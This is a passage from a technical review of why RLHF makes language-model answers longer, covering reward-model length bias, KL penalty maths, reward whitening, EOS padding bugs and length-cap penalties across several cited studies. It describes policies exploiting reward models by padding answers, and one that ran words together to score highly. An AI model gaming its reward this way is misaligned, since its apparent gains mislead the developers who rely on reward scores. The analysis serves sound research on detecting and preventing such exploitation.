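Soumik's result seems the better guide to padding, although it rests on only 50 pairs. Those pairs differ mainly in length, which is closer to what happens when a policy pads its answers, while ordinary pairs differ in many other ways too. Correlations this close to zero are also a little suspicious, because longer answers are often better, so even a fair judge should favour them somewhat.

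Evaluators can also correct for length statistically. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to human judgments, predicting which summary a person preferred from the identity of the two models and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gave the expected preference at equal length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar adjustment to automatic judging, estimating what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the correction raised the benchmark's agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, and it lowered the scores of openly available models trained with RLHF the most.

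Researchers can also change the instructions they give human judges. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI's researchers asked labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget and judge which summary used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on judged quality, which suggests that people's preference for longer text depends partly on what they are asked.

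In recent papers, correcting for length has removed some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning. In *Where and What to Reward* (2026), policies trained with a reward model on open-ended prompts wrote longer answers than those trained without such prompts. Adjusting for length and markdown formatting lowered their win rates on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points but didn't change the ranking. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) compared a policy trained for quality alone with one trained with the paper's own length-control method. The quality-only policy wrote much longer answers, but at equal length it scored 16.6 on hard prompts against 17.3 for the length-controlled policy, and 46.2 against 48.3 on creative writing. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the extra length didn't measurably improve quality.

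### A task where PPO won at every length

Summarization provides the strongest contrast to the WebGPT result. Huang and colleagues reproduced Stiennon's experiment, in which models write short summaries of Reddit posts. They had GPT-3.5 compare each summary with a human-written one, and plotted the win rate against the summary's length relative to the human one.

PPO summaries were generally longer than SFT summaries, and longer summaries won more often. But at every relative length, the PPO policy had a higher win rate than the SFT model, with or without reward whitening. Huang and colleagues leave open whether longer summaries win because GPT-3.5 is biased toward length or because they are better. Their main plot shows one training run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. In other runs, two 1-billion-parameter policies reached high rewards but won less than 20% of comparisons with the human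 summaries. One of them ran its words together without spaces, so a policy that can't gain much from length may still exploit the reward model in other ways.

Using GPT-3.5 as the judge is unlikely to explain PPO's lead at matched lengths, because Stiennon and colleagues found the same result with human raters. Their RLHF model beat the supervised baseline at all summary lengths.

The two studies differ in several ways that could matter.

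| | Singhal and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Long-form answers, technical answers, dialogue | Summaries of Reddit posts |
| Length cap in training | 156 or 256 tokens | 53 tokens |
| Parameters trained | A small added set (LoRA) | All |
| Answers sampled in training | About 10,000 to 13,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Judge | AlpacaFarm's simulated raters | GPT-3.5, with a prompt that discourages irrelevant detail |
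| Measure at matched length | Reward-model score | Win rate |

The findings don't strictly conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Singhal and colleagues found little gain in the reward model's score at matched length on WebGPT, while Huang and colleagues found a gain in a judge's preferences. The two measures can diverge, since length-only PPO improved win rates with a reward that couldn't measure quality.

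The length cap is probably the most important of the other differences. A 30-token summary can't double in length before it reaches the cap, whereas the average WebGPT answer more than doubled. If PPO can't gain much reward from length, it has to increase reward in other ways or stop improving. The cap also keeps the two models' lengths close enough for a meaningful comparison. The preference data also favored length less strongly, with a median of 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones.

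Differences in training may also matter. LoRA restricts how the policy can change because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. Huang and colleagues also trained on roughly 80 times as many sampled answers. A short, restricted run may learn only the simplest change that raises the reward, which is to delay the EOS token. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

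A better reward model is a less convincing explanation, because Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model wasn't consistently more accurate than Singhal's. It matched 69% of the validation labels, which is more than Singhal's WebGPT model, about the same as the Stack Exchange model, and less than the RLCD model.

### What the length share shows about cause

A low NRG share shows that a policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, as the reward explanation predicts. But the share would also be low if the reward model rewarded other qualities too and PPO mostly increased length because that was the easiest to learn.

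The WebGPT numbers hint that this happened to some extent. About half of the variation in that reward model's scores is unrelated to length, so some SFT answers must have scored well above others of the same length, yet PPO captured almost none of that reward. Longer answers score higher on nearly every prompt, so updates that favor length add up, as they did when the reward model was trained, while other improvements may differ from prompt to prompt. Some of the variation unrelated to length may be noise that no policy could learn to exploit. But if a longer or less restricted run would have captured more of that reward, the optimizer's settings are partly responsible for the 2%, even though the bias itself is in the reward model.

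A later experiment shows that a policy can improve a great deal with almost no increase in answer length, even when standard training makes its answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, standard GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. A version that scales the reward according to length raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8, while its answers grew only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens.

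Length-only PPO also partly tests the strong optimizer explanation, because its reward stops favouring extra tokens once an answer reaches the target length. With the KL penalty, answers ended up shorter than the target on WebGPT (118 tokens against 156) and RLCD (98 against 120), and almost exactly at the target on Stack Exchange (252 against 250). PPO showed no tendency to add length that the reward didn't favour, but the KL penalty could have hidden a mild tendency by pulling answers back towards the shorter SFT ones.

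Without the KL penalty, however, average length exceeded the target on two datasets, into the range where every further token lowers the reward. RLCD answers averaged 163 tokens against a target of 120, and WebGPT answers averaged 167 against 156. This may be due to different length limits in training and evaluation, rather than PPO lengthening answers against its own reward. On both datasets, training cut answers off at 156 tokens, while evaluation let them run to 256, so during training an answer that would have reached 250 tokens received the same reward as one that stopped at 156.

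## The KL penalty and reward normalization

How much longer answers become during RLHF depends on the strength of the reward model's preference for long answers relative to the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward the SFT model's usual lengths. Several common ways of rescaling the reward change that balance, and one of them may add its own length incentive.

### From a reward slope to extra tokens

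For a single prompt, PPO tries to maximize the average of r(y) − β log[π(y) / π_SFT(y)] over the policy's answers. Moving the score inside the logarithm gives the average of

−β log[π(y) / (π_SFT(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between the policy and another distribution:

π*(y) = π_SFT(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is π* itself, which is the SFT model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) build on this standard result in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a study of what happens when developers remove one bias from a reward model.

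Suppose that each extra token raises the score by a, and that the rest of the score has nothing to do with length. The factor for an answer of ℓ tokens is then exp(aℓ/β). If the SFT model's answers to the prompt have normally distributed lengths, with mean μ and standard deviation s, the policy's lengths follow

exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / (2s²) + aℓ/β)

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a new mean:

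new mean = μ + a·s²/β

The extra length is proportional to the slope a and to s², and inversely proportional to β. It increases with s because an SFT model whose answers vary widely in length gives long answers a fair probability, so the KL penalty for writing them is small.

If a is zero, the formula gives no extra length at any β, so the KL penalty can change the size of a length bias but can't create one.

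Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT results give a rough value for a. Average reward rose from −0.45 to 0.25 as average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, so if length explains the whole gain, a is 0.70 / 130, or about 0.0054. The paper doesn't report s, so the calculation below assumes 30. That is plausible because the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens, 41 more than the mean. If lengths are normally distributed, the longest of eight is on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so s would be about 29.

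| β | Predicted extra tokens | Observed extra tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 121 | 130 |
| 0.12 | 40 | 20 |

The close match at 0.04 is partly luck. An increase of 121 tokens is four standard deviations, and few real distributions stay normal that far out. If the SFT model instead had a fixed 1% chance of stopping at every token, the probability of an answer would fall by about 1% with each extra token, while the factor exp(a/β) would raise it by 14%. Only the cap would then limit the optimal length. WebGPT answers vary less in length than that, but a moderately long tail would still make the formula's prediction too low.

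The length caps, 156 tokens in training and 256 in evaluation, also affected the observed figure. Since answers averaged 230 tokens, many must have reached the evaluation cap.

The slope doesn't seem to be constant either. In the run with β at 0.12, reward rose by 0.39 over only 20 extra tokens, a slope of 0.0195. With that slope, the formula would predict 146 extra tokens at the higher β, about seven times the number observed. The formula also describes the optimum, which a PPO run of 150 to 200 updates may not reach. It is therefore more useful for identifying which factors affect length, and in which direction, than for predicting the number of tokens.

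### Why β means little without the reward's scale

Multiplying every score by c turns exp(r/β) into exp(cr/β), which is the same as exp(r / (β/c)). Doubling the scores therefore has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. In the WebGPT example, either change would double the predicted growth in length, from 121 tokens to 242.

Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. Accuracy on preference pairs depends only on the ranking, so it cannot be used to detect this difference. But adding a constant to every score leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt, because the normalizer Z cancels it.

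The Bradley-Terry loss gives scores a natural scale, on which a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being preferred. But if the reward model's predicted probabilities become more extreme as training continues, the gaps between its scores widen, even if its rankings stay the same. With β fixed, this weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

Huang and colleagues set β to 0.05 for all model sizes. On validation data, the scores had an average standard deviation of 1.66 for the 1-billion-parameter reward models, 1.36 for the 2.8-billion ones and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion ones. Dividing β by these figures gives 0.030, 0.037 and 0.026, so relative to the spread of the scores, the penalty was about 40% stronger for the 2.8-billion models than for the 6.9-billion ones. This comparison is rough because some of the spread comes from differences between prompts, which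 don't affect the optimum. Even so, comparing β across papers is risky when they don't report the spread of their scores.

### What happened when researchers raised β

Singhal and colleagues raised β from 0.04 to 0.12 on all three datasets. Training did not converge with larger values. The last two columns show win rates against ordinary PPO with β at 0.04.

| Dataset | SFT model | PPO, β = 0.04 | PPO, β = 0.12 | Win rate, SFT model | Win rate, β = 0.12 |
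| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 tokens, reward −0.45 | 230 tokens, reward 0.25 | 120 tokens, reward −0.06 | 42% | 45% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 tokens, reward 0.05 | 257 tokens, reward 0.74 | 250 tokens, reward 0.30 | 42% | 45% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens, reward 4.4 | 94 tokens, reward 5.50 | 97 tokens, reward 5.20 | 37% | 43% |

The higher β made answers much shorter only on WebGPT. The formula may explain why it didn't on Stack Exchange. The reward slope there is about 0.013, and s is about 32, estimated from the longest of eight SFT answers, so the predicted growth is over 300 tokens at the lower β and about 110 at the higher one. Answers could grow by only about 50 tokens before reaching the cap, and under both policies they grew by nearly that much.

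RLCD is harder to explain, because answers became slightly longer at the higher β, and neither policy's average was near the cap. A 3-token difference between single runs means little, but tripling β should have had a visible effect. With a slope of 0.031 and an s of about 41, the formula predicts that answers will grow by 1,300 tokens at the lower β and more than 400 at the higher one, but they grew by only 35 and 38. The formula also assumes that lengths are normally distributed, which they can't be with an average of 59 tokens and a standard deviation of 41.

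If something other than β stopped RLCD answers from growing, raising β would have little effect on their length. The reward may have stopped rising with length. The reward model was trained on preference data whose answers average 45 tokens, with few twice that long. Training may also have ended too early for the answers to grow further.

For RLCD, the higher β reduced the NRG from about 0.25 to 0.12, calculated by multiplying each run's reward gain by its non-length share. The stronger penalty therefore removed about half of the improvement at matched length without reducing the extra length. The win rate of 43% is significantly below 50%, and the judge's preference for longer answers can't explain the loss because the two policies' answers were about equally long.

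*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger sweep. Its main proposal is a new kind of reward model, but the researchers first tested how much tuning reinforcement learning alone could reduce the growth in length. They varied β together with the learning rate, PPO's clipping range, the number of answers collected per round and a limit on the reward. For each setting, they plotted a language-model judge's score against average length, then compared the best scores that different settings reached at the same length, so that a change that only made answers shorter and worse wouldn't count as an improvement.

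A larger β prevented excessive growth in length, but it also kept the policy closer to the SFT model and lowered the policy's score against that model. When the researchers also limited the reward, β had little effect at lengths near the SFT model's. They found no simple rule for choosing the settings.

In both studies, raising β shortens responses but also reduces the improvement. This supports only the weak version of the optimizer explanation.

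### When β changes during training

Some implementations adjust β during training. In Huang and colleagues' 2023 guide to the RLHF code that OpenAI released in 2019, β starts at 0.15, and the code changes it after each batch to bring the KL divergence toward a target of 6. The reward's scale then matters much less, because if the scores double, the code raises β until the divergence is back on target.

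The target works as a budget. Under the normal distribution used above, moving the mean by Δ tokens costs a divergence of Δ²/(2s²). A policy that spent a budget K entirely on length could lengthen its answers by

Δ = s·√(2K)

With s = 30 and K = 6, that is 104 tokens for any nonzero reward slope. The target of 6 was for 24-token continuations of text, so it may not suit long answers.

Singhal and colleagues used TRL, Hugging Face's training library, and don't report whether β was fixed. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, the documentation for one TRL version, lists adaptive β as the default. Adaptive β could have narrowed the threefold gap between their two settings, but not by much. OpenAI's code changes β by at most 20% × (batch size / 10,000) per update. With batches of 64, that is 0.13% per update, or up to 29% over 200 updates.

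### KL charges add up over tokens

Hugging Face's current TRL documentation, *PPO Trainer*, describes the penalty as β times the sum of the tokens' KL terms, not their average. If a policy differs from the SFT model throughout an answer, the penalty therefore grows with the answer's length.

Suppose the policy's drift from the reference model averages 0.05 per token. With β at 0.04, the KL penalty is 0.20 for a 100-token answer and 0.46 for a 230-token answer. Each extra token adds 0.002 to the penalty, less than the 0.0054 it adds to the reward on WebGPT, so longer answers still score higher. With β at 0.12, each extra token adds 0.006 to the penalty, more than it adds to the reward, so longer answers score lower.

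The formula for the optimum already accounts for drift that increases reward. But a policy partway through training also drifts in ways that don't increase reward, and this drift adds to the KL penalty at every token. That might be why WebGPT's extra length fell from 130 tokens to 20 when β tripled, instead of falling only to a third.

The KL penalty isn't a length penalty in the ordinary sense, because an extra token adds nothing to it where the policy and the SFT model agree. But the policy is always penalized for continuing where the SFT model would have stopped. The size of that penalty depends heavily on how the SFT model's lengths are distributed. If they are normally distributed with s at 30, raising the average from 100 tokens to 230 produces a divergence of 9.4, or a penalty of 0.38 when β is 0.04. If the SFT model instead has a constant 1% chance of stopping at each token, the policy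 only has to lower that chance to about 0.43%, for a total divergence of about 0.5 and a penalty of 0.02. Both penalties are smaller than the reward gain of 0.70.

The longest of eight SFT answers was 1.4 times the average length on WebGPT and twice the average on RLCD. If the model had a constant chance of stopping at each token, the longest would be about 2.7 times the average. RLCD is therefore closer to the case in which extra length adds little to the KL penalty. This would help explain why tripling β left RLCD answers as long as before.

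The penalty also doesn't limit how far a policy can drift if the reward is large enough. In two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs, the summaries mostly lost to the human-written ones. The KL divergence in those runs was about 50 and 85, for summaries of at most 53 tokens. With β set to 0.05, the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points of reward, but the two runs still ended with a higher total reward than other runs.

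A bug can turn the KL penalty into a reward for length. The penalty term for a single token is negative whenever the policy gives that token a lower probability than the SFT model does, but its expected value can't be negative if the tokens are sampled from the policy's own distribution. It can become negative if the code samples from one distribution and calculates probabilities from another, for example by forbidding the EOS token until a minimum length. The policy then receives a small reward per token on average, so longer answers receive more. An older TRL trainer from Hugging Face prints a warning when the divergence falls below −1 and lists incorrect generation settings as a possible cause.

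### Four operations that people call normalization

Papers and code use "reward normalization" for several operations, which affect length in different ways. In the table, SD stands for a standard deviation.

| Operation | What the code does | Applies to | Effect on the optimal policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centering | Subtracts a constant | The answer's score | None |
| Running-average scaling | Subtracts a running mean and divides by a running SD | The answer's score, before the KL terms | Same as multiplying β by the SD |
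| Whitening | Divides by the batch SD, with or without keeping the mean | Every token's reward, after the KL terms | Adds a constant to every token |
| Clipping | Limits the score to between −c and c | The answer's score, before the KL terms | Removes any reward for length beyond the limits |

Like Stiennon and colleagues, Huang and colleagues shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries average zero. The shift doesn't affect the optimum, but it changes how severe a fixed EOS penalty of −1 is relative to an ordinary score. OpenAI's 2019 code also divided by the standard deviation, so that scores of the original language model's outputs had mean 0 and variance 1. This one-time rescaling gives β a more consistent meaning across reward models.

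**Running-average scaling.** Singhal and colleagues rescaled the score using the mean and standard deviation of each batch's scores, averaged over recent batches. Answers averaged 128 tokens on WebGPT (230 under ordinary PPO), 249 on Stack Exchange (257) and 82 on RLCD (94). Their win rates against ordinary PPO were 49%, 46% and 41%. On WebGPT, scaling removed most of the extra length with almost no loss in win rate. On RLCD, it shortened answers where a higher β had not, but it also removed most of PPO's advantage over the SFT model, which won 37% against ordinary PPO.

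Dividing the score by its standard deviation is equivalent to multiplying β by that standard deviation, so scaling might just have the effect of a higher β. On WebGPT, the scaled run ended with 128 tokens and a reward of −0.05, close to the 120 tokens and −0.06 of the run with β at 0.12. That would fit a standard deviation of 3, but the paper doesn't report the value, and 3 looks too high. With a slope of 0.0054 and an s of 30, length would account for a standard deviation of 0.16 in the scores of answers to one prompt. The within-prompt correlation of 0.72 then implies a total standard deviation of about 0.22, or 0.81 with the steeper slope of 0.0195. Differences between prompts would increase these figures, but if the standard deviation was still below 1, scaling made the scores larger and the KL penalty relatively weaker, which should have made answers longer.

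So scaling may have shortened answers in some other way, possibly through the value model, whose loss grows with the square of the reward's scale. The older Hugging Face trainer adds this loss to the policy's loss and can then limit the size of the combined update. A larger value loss would leave less of each update for the policy, which would learn more slowly and end with shorter answers and a lower reward. The scaled runs did have lower rewards on all three datasets, but a stronger KL penalty would also lower rewards, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

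*ODIN* tested clipping the reward model's score r to clip(r, −c, c) before subtracting the KL penalty. With a well-chosen c, PPO reached a higher judge score at lengths close to the SFT model's. The paper also tested clipping with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces the value model with the score of the policy's most likely answer. A suitable c helped there too, but c = 1 was low enough to hinder learning because better answers no longer received higher scores.

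The exponential formula explains why β matters less with clipping. Once an answer's score reaches c, further length adds no reward, so the slope a is zero beyond that point. If β is already low enough for the policy to reach c, lowering it further won't make answers longer.

The WebGPT averages show why c needs careful tuning. Suppose reward starts at −0.45 for 100 tokens and rises by 0.0054 per token. A c of 0.5 has no effect until answers reach about 276 tokens, which is too late to help. A c of 0.1 stops the reward for extra length at about 202 tokens, but it also raises every score below −0.1 to −0.1. A typical SFT answer scores well below −0.1, so most answers would get the same score at the start, and PPO would have little to learn from. Centering the scores before clipping would avoid this, even though subtracting a constant makes no difference to the optimum when rewards aren't clipped.

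### The constant that whitening adds

Huang and colleagues trained policies with and without reward whitening. The policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred less often. At equal length, the two kinds of policy performed about equally well, so whitening seems to have affected length more than quality.

It isn't obvious why whitening should do this. It acts on token rewards that already include the KL terms, so it rescales the score and the KL penalty together. Rescaling preserves their ratio, so by the equivalence above it should also preserve the optimum, but the code does more than rescale.

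The whitening function subtracts the batch mean m from every token's reward and divides by the batch standard deviation. It then adds m back if an option called shift_mean is false, as it is for rewards. (The text of both guides by Huang and colleagues describes the option the other way round, but the code is clear. Another library's documentation, AgentScope's *Source code for trinity.algorithm.utils*, also describes the mean as restored when the option is false.) The mean that the function adds back is the original one, without rescaling. A token's new reward is therefore

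rₜ/SD + m(1 − 1/SD)

The second part is the same for every token. It is negative when the mean is positive and the standard deviation is below 1.

If we ignore the KL terms, a 40-token answer with a score of 4 on its last token has a mean reward of 4/40 = 0.1 per token. The variance is 16/40 − 0.1² = 0.39, so the standard deviation is about 0.62.

| Version | Each of tokens 1–39 | Token 40 | Total |
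| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original rewards | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Division by the SD only | 0 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Whitening, mean restored | −0.06 | 6.35 | 4.00 |
| Whitening, mean removed | −0.16 | 6.24 | 0 |

After the mean is restored, each of the 39 tokens that had no reward before has a reward of −0.06. The operation looks harmless because the last token's reward increases to offset this, keeping the total at 4.

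Whitening can make an answer's total reward depend on its length. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 20 tokens and another of 60, and both score 4. The mean is 8/80, again 0.1, and the standard deviation is again 0.62. After whitening, the short answer's rewards add up to 5.20 and the long answer's to 2.80, so the policy receives almost twice as much reward for the short one even though the scores were equal. In the original units, ten extra tokens lower the total reward by about 0.38 points, so they have to raise the answer's score by at least that much to make up for it.

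This length incentive comes from the training code and would exist even if the reward model ignored length. It is therefore the kind of mechanism the strong optimizer explanation requires, although here it shortens answers. The incentive reverses if the batch's mean reward is negative and the standard deviation is still below 1, because the constant is then positive and each extra token adds reward. In the 40-token example, a score of −4 would give each token 0.06. A score above about 6.4 also reverses the sign, because the standard deviation in that example then exceeds 1.

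Centering sets the zero point of the scores, so it can determine whether whitening penalizes or rewards length. The effect may even reverse during training. In two examples from Huang and colleagues, summaries from a 1-billion-parameter SFT model score −3.4 and −4.0, while those from the PPO policy score 2.9 and 1.3. If such scores were typical, whitening would have encouraged length early in training and discouraged it later.

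The value model could remove the constant from the advantages by learning to predict it only if every answer had the same number of tokens left. But the number of remaining tokens depends on whether the policy produces the EOS token. Suppose that at some point half of the answers stop and the other half continue for 40 more tokens, with a deduction of 0.06 per token. The value model will predict an average further deduction of 1.2. Stopping then gives a return 1.2 higher than predicted, and continuing gives one 1.2 lower.

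OpenAI's original code avoided this problem because, as Huang and colleagues describe, it always sampled the same number of tokens and didn't stop at EOS. Adding a constant to each of 24 tokens changes every answer's total by the same amount, so it can't favor short answers. The constant can matter only when later code applies whitening to answers of varying length.

### Whether padding cancels the charge

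A batch of answers is stored as a rectangular table, with padding after the shorter answers or before the prompts. A mask marks the positions that hold real tokens. Whether whitening penalizes longer answers depends on how the code treats the padded positions.

The older Hugging Face trainer sets the rewards at padded positions to zero and uses the mask to exclude them from the mean and standard deviation. It then whitens all the rewards, which shifts those at padded positions by the same constant as the rest, and doesn't reset them to zero before calculating advantages. If the padding comes after the answer, any negative rewards there lower the advantage of the answer's last token.

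In the example with two answers, the short one has 40 padded positions. With the GAE parameter λ at 1, the penalties at those positions add up to 2.40 and reduce the short answer's total from 5.20 to 2.80, the same as the long answer's, so the length penalty disappears. With λ at 0.95, distant positions count for less, and the padding subtracts only about 1.0 at the short answer's last token, so part of the length penalty remains. If the padding comes before the prompt, nothing follows the answer and the length penalty applies in full.

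verl, another training library, skips masked positions when it calculates advantages. Whitening token rewards before that calculation would therefore leave the length charge in place.

The whitening function that Huang and colleagues print has no mask. If their training code included padded positions in both the whitening and the advantages, the constant would have applied to the same number of positions in every answer and couldn't explain much of the shortening. If the code excluded padding from the advantages, the constant would have made longer summaries less rewarding whenever the mean was positive and the standard deviation was below 1. The constant may therefore explain their shorter summaries, but they didn't test this.

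Dividing the token rewards by their standard deviation, without subtracting or restoring a mean, would test whether the constant shortens summaries, because it keeps the rescaling and removes the constant. If summaries became as long as they were without whitening, the constant would be the likely cause. If they stayed short, the cause would have to be the rescaling itself, for example through its effect on the value model. Reward whitening is off by default in the current Hugging Face trainer, so developers who keep the default settings don't face this problem.

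## End-of-sequence handling and length caps

The length of an answer depends on how well training teaches the policy when to produce the EOS token. Developers affect this through which padding token they choose, where they read the reward model's score, and how they treat answers that reach the length cap without ending. Papers often don't report these choices.

### When EOS doubles as padding

Fine-tuning code excludes padding from the loss so that the model doesn't learn to write it. The code usually identifies padding by its token ID. If the developer has also made EOS the padding token, the real EOS at the end of each demonstration has the same ID and is excluded too, so the model doesn't learn where demonstrations end.

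The mistake is easy to make because GPT-2 and similar models have no padding token. Their pretraining doesn't need one because it packs documents end to end, with EOS between them. Huang and colleagues describe reusing EOS for padding as common practice, and the example code for an older PPO trainer in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* does it too.

In a forum thread, *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user describes fine-tuning a small version of GPT-2 on texts with EOS tokens. The loss fell steadily, but the model always wrote until it reached the maximum length. Another user with the same problem traced it to a data-preparation function that masks every padding token. This masking leaves EOS out of the loss, so the loss can fall even though the model isn't learning to produce EOS. A fix proposed on GitHub addresses the same symptom in a fine-tuned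 LLaMA model, caused instead by the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens and had an empty string as its EOS token.

Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token and report that their trained policies always learned to end their summaries. They warn that reusing the EOS token for padding could worsen the growth in length that RLHF already causes, though they didn't train a policy that way.

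This bug can't explain much of the growth in length between an SFT model and the policy PPO trains from it, because it would lengthen the SFT model's answers too. Singhal's WebGPT model averaged 100 tokens before PPO, under an evaluation cap of 256, so it had clearly learned to stop. The bug could still matter during PPO. If the code masks every token with the padding ID, it also drops the EOS token from the policy's loss, and PPO can no longer directly reinforce a decision to stop.

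### Where the reward model's score comes from

A reward model produces a number at every token, but its training loss usually uses only the number at EOS. Huang and colleagues printed these numbers for one summary written by a 1-billion-parameter policy. The table leaves out the middle of the summary, as they did.

| Token | Score at that token |
| --- | --- |
| Be | −4.87 |
| en | −4.47 |
| with | −5.85 |
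| GF | −4.99 |
| for | −7.04 |
| 5 | −6.57 |
| … | … |
| leave | −4.63 |
| me | −3.93 |
| alone | −1.83 |
| ? | 0.24 |
| EOS | 0.65 |

The reward model's output layer produces a number at every position, but training tied only the last one, the intended score, to human preferences. Huang and colleagues found that the other numbers were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they looked at.

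An answer that reaches the cap has no EOS token, so the code has to read the score at another token, typically the last one. If the cap had fallen after "5", this summary would have scored −6.57. If it had fallen after the question mark, the score would have been 0.24, almost as high as for the finished summary. With this reward model, cutting an answer off usually lowers its score a lot, even without an explicit penalty. That is an accident of training, and another reward model might give unfinished text high scores.

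Padding can also cause an error here. Huang and colleagues' code finds the end of an answer by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one position. If EOS is also the padding token, the first padding token is the answer's own EOS, so the code reads the score one token too early. In the example, it would return 0.24 instead of 0.65.

Some code deliberately reads the score before EOS. According to the 2023 guide by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's later summarization code takes the score at the token just before EOS, although Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper describes the same project as using the score at EOS. A language model processes text from left to right, so a score taken before EOS can't reflect whether EOS follows. The reward model can then detect a cut-off answer only from its text, such as a sentence that stops partway, and an answer cut off at the end of a sentence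 would look finished.

### A penalty of −1

The usual remedy is an EOS penalty, which Huang and colleagues call the "EOS trick". The policy samples a fixed number of tokens (53 in their case), and the code discards everything after the first EOS. If there is no EOS, the code replaces the reward model's score with −1. Huang and colleagues inferred this procedure from OpenAI's code and from the original summaries, which always ended with an EOS token in under 48 tokens.

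The −1 score comes from OpenAI's 2019 code, where it was used slightly differently. That code sampled 24 tokens and looked for a period between tokens 16 and 24. If it found one, it cut the text there and scored it. Otherwise, it gave the text −1. Because the code standardized the scores, −1 was one standard deviation below the original model's average.

Whether a score of −1 for failing to stop acts as a penalty depends on how the reward model scores finished summaries. In one of Huang and colleagues' logged examples, the finished summary scores 4.50, so failing to stop would have lowered its score by 5.5 points. Another example, from an SFT model, scores −3.42, so a policy that typically wrote summaries with that score would gain 2.4 points by never stopping.

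That second example is one of several answers to the same Reddit post, all scored by a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. Another answer, from the base model without any fine-tuning, repeats itself and breaks off mid-sentence. The table shows the scores under two kinds of EOS penalty. In the last column, every score is raised by 5 before the penalty is applied, which doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

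| Answer | Original score | Cut-off answer set to −1 | Cut-off answer loses 1 point | Add 5 to all, then set cut-off answer to −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO policy, finished | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 7.87 |
| Human, finished | −1.66 | −1.66 | −1.66 | 3.34 |
| SFT model, finished | −3.42 | −3.42 | −3.42 | 1.58 |
| Base model, cut off | −6.72 | −1.00 | −7.72 | −1.00 |

When the repetitive, unfinished answer gets a fixed score of −1, it ranks above both the human summary and the SFT model's. After the shift it ranks last, although the reward model's preferences haven't changed. Deducting a point from its reward-model score instead keeps it last, whatever constant the developer adds to the scores.

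A fixed replacement score can therefore lengthen answers even if the reward model ignores length, as the strong optimizer explanation requires. This happens only if typical finished answers score below −1 and the policy sometimes reaches the cap, since otherwise PPO never receives the higher reward. Huang and colleagues avoided this by centering the scores on human summaries, and their policies learned to stop. Without centering, the offset depends on chance. The average validation score of their 2.8-billion-parameter reward models was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 across random seeds. If those figures predate the centering, a seed one standard deviation below the average would have had a mean score of about −1.5, so a replacement score of −1 would have been higher than the average answer's score.

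Deducting points also has a weakness, because the reward model was never trained to produce the score being reduced. In the token-by-token example, deducting 1 gives −7.57 if the cap falls after "5" and −0.76 if it falls after the question mark, so the cap's position matters far more than the deduction. The deduction's strength also depends on the scale of the scores. At the WebGPT slope of about 0.0054 per token, deducting 1 point offsets the gain from about 185 extra tokens. If the scores doubled, it would offset the gain from half as many.

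Neither kind of penalty removes a reward model's preference for longer answers among those that fit under the cap. If longer answers score higher, the policy maximizes its reward under an EOS penalty by writing almost up to the cap and then stopping.

### What current libraries do

The PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library is based on Huang and colleagues' paper but uses a deduction instead of a fixed score. The documentation recommends the deduction, but it is off by default, and so is the stop token, so a developer who wants the full EOS trick has to turn on both. Hugging Face's summarization benchmark uses both, with a deduction of 1, and its 1-billion-parameter policy reached a win rate of 64.7%, against 33.0% for the SFT model. There is no matching run without the deduction, so we can't tell from this result how much the deduction contributed.

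Other trainers can leave cut-off answers out of the loss. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* advises against this because, if many answers are cut off, there may be no tokens left to average over, which would make the KL term undefined.

In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, kalomaze also objects to filtering in principle, arguing that people who use a model don't filter out its overlong answers, so training that does filter them puts no direct pressure on the model to avoid them. This kind of filtering was introduced by DAPO, a training recipe. According to verl documentation quoted in the post, most of DAPO's experiments, including the best one, ran without the filter because it overlapped with a length penalty. kalomaze objects that the filter and the penalty aren't interchangeable, which seems right as far as incentives go. An EOS penalty makes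 cut-off answers less probable, whereas filtered answers have no direct effect on the policy, so any change in how often they occur has to come from what the policy learns on finished answers.

A cap can also keep the developer from noticing that answers are getting longer. If training cuts answers at 156 tokens, the average length in the training log can't exceed 156, even if the policy's answers would keep growing without the cap. The PPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library logs the number of EOS tokens, which would fall as more answers reach the cap. For another trainer, the *TRL documentation* lists both the average length of all answers and the average length of those that end with EOS.

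### The same total reward in a different place

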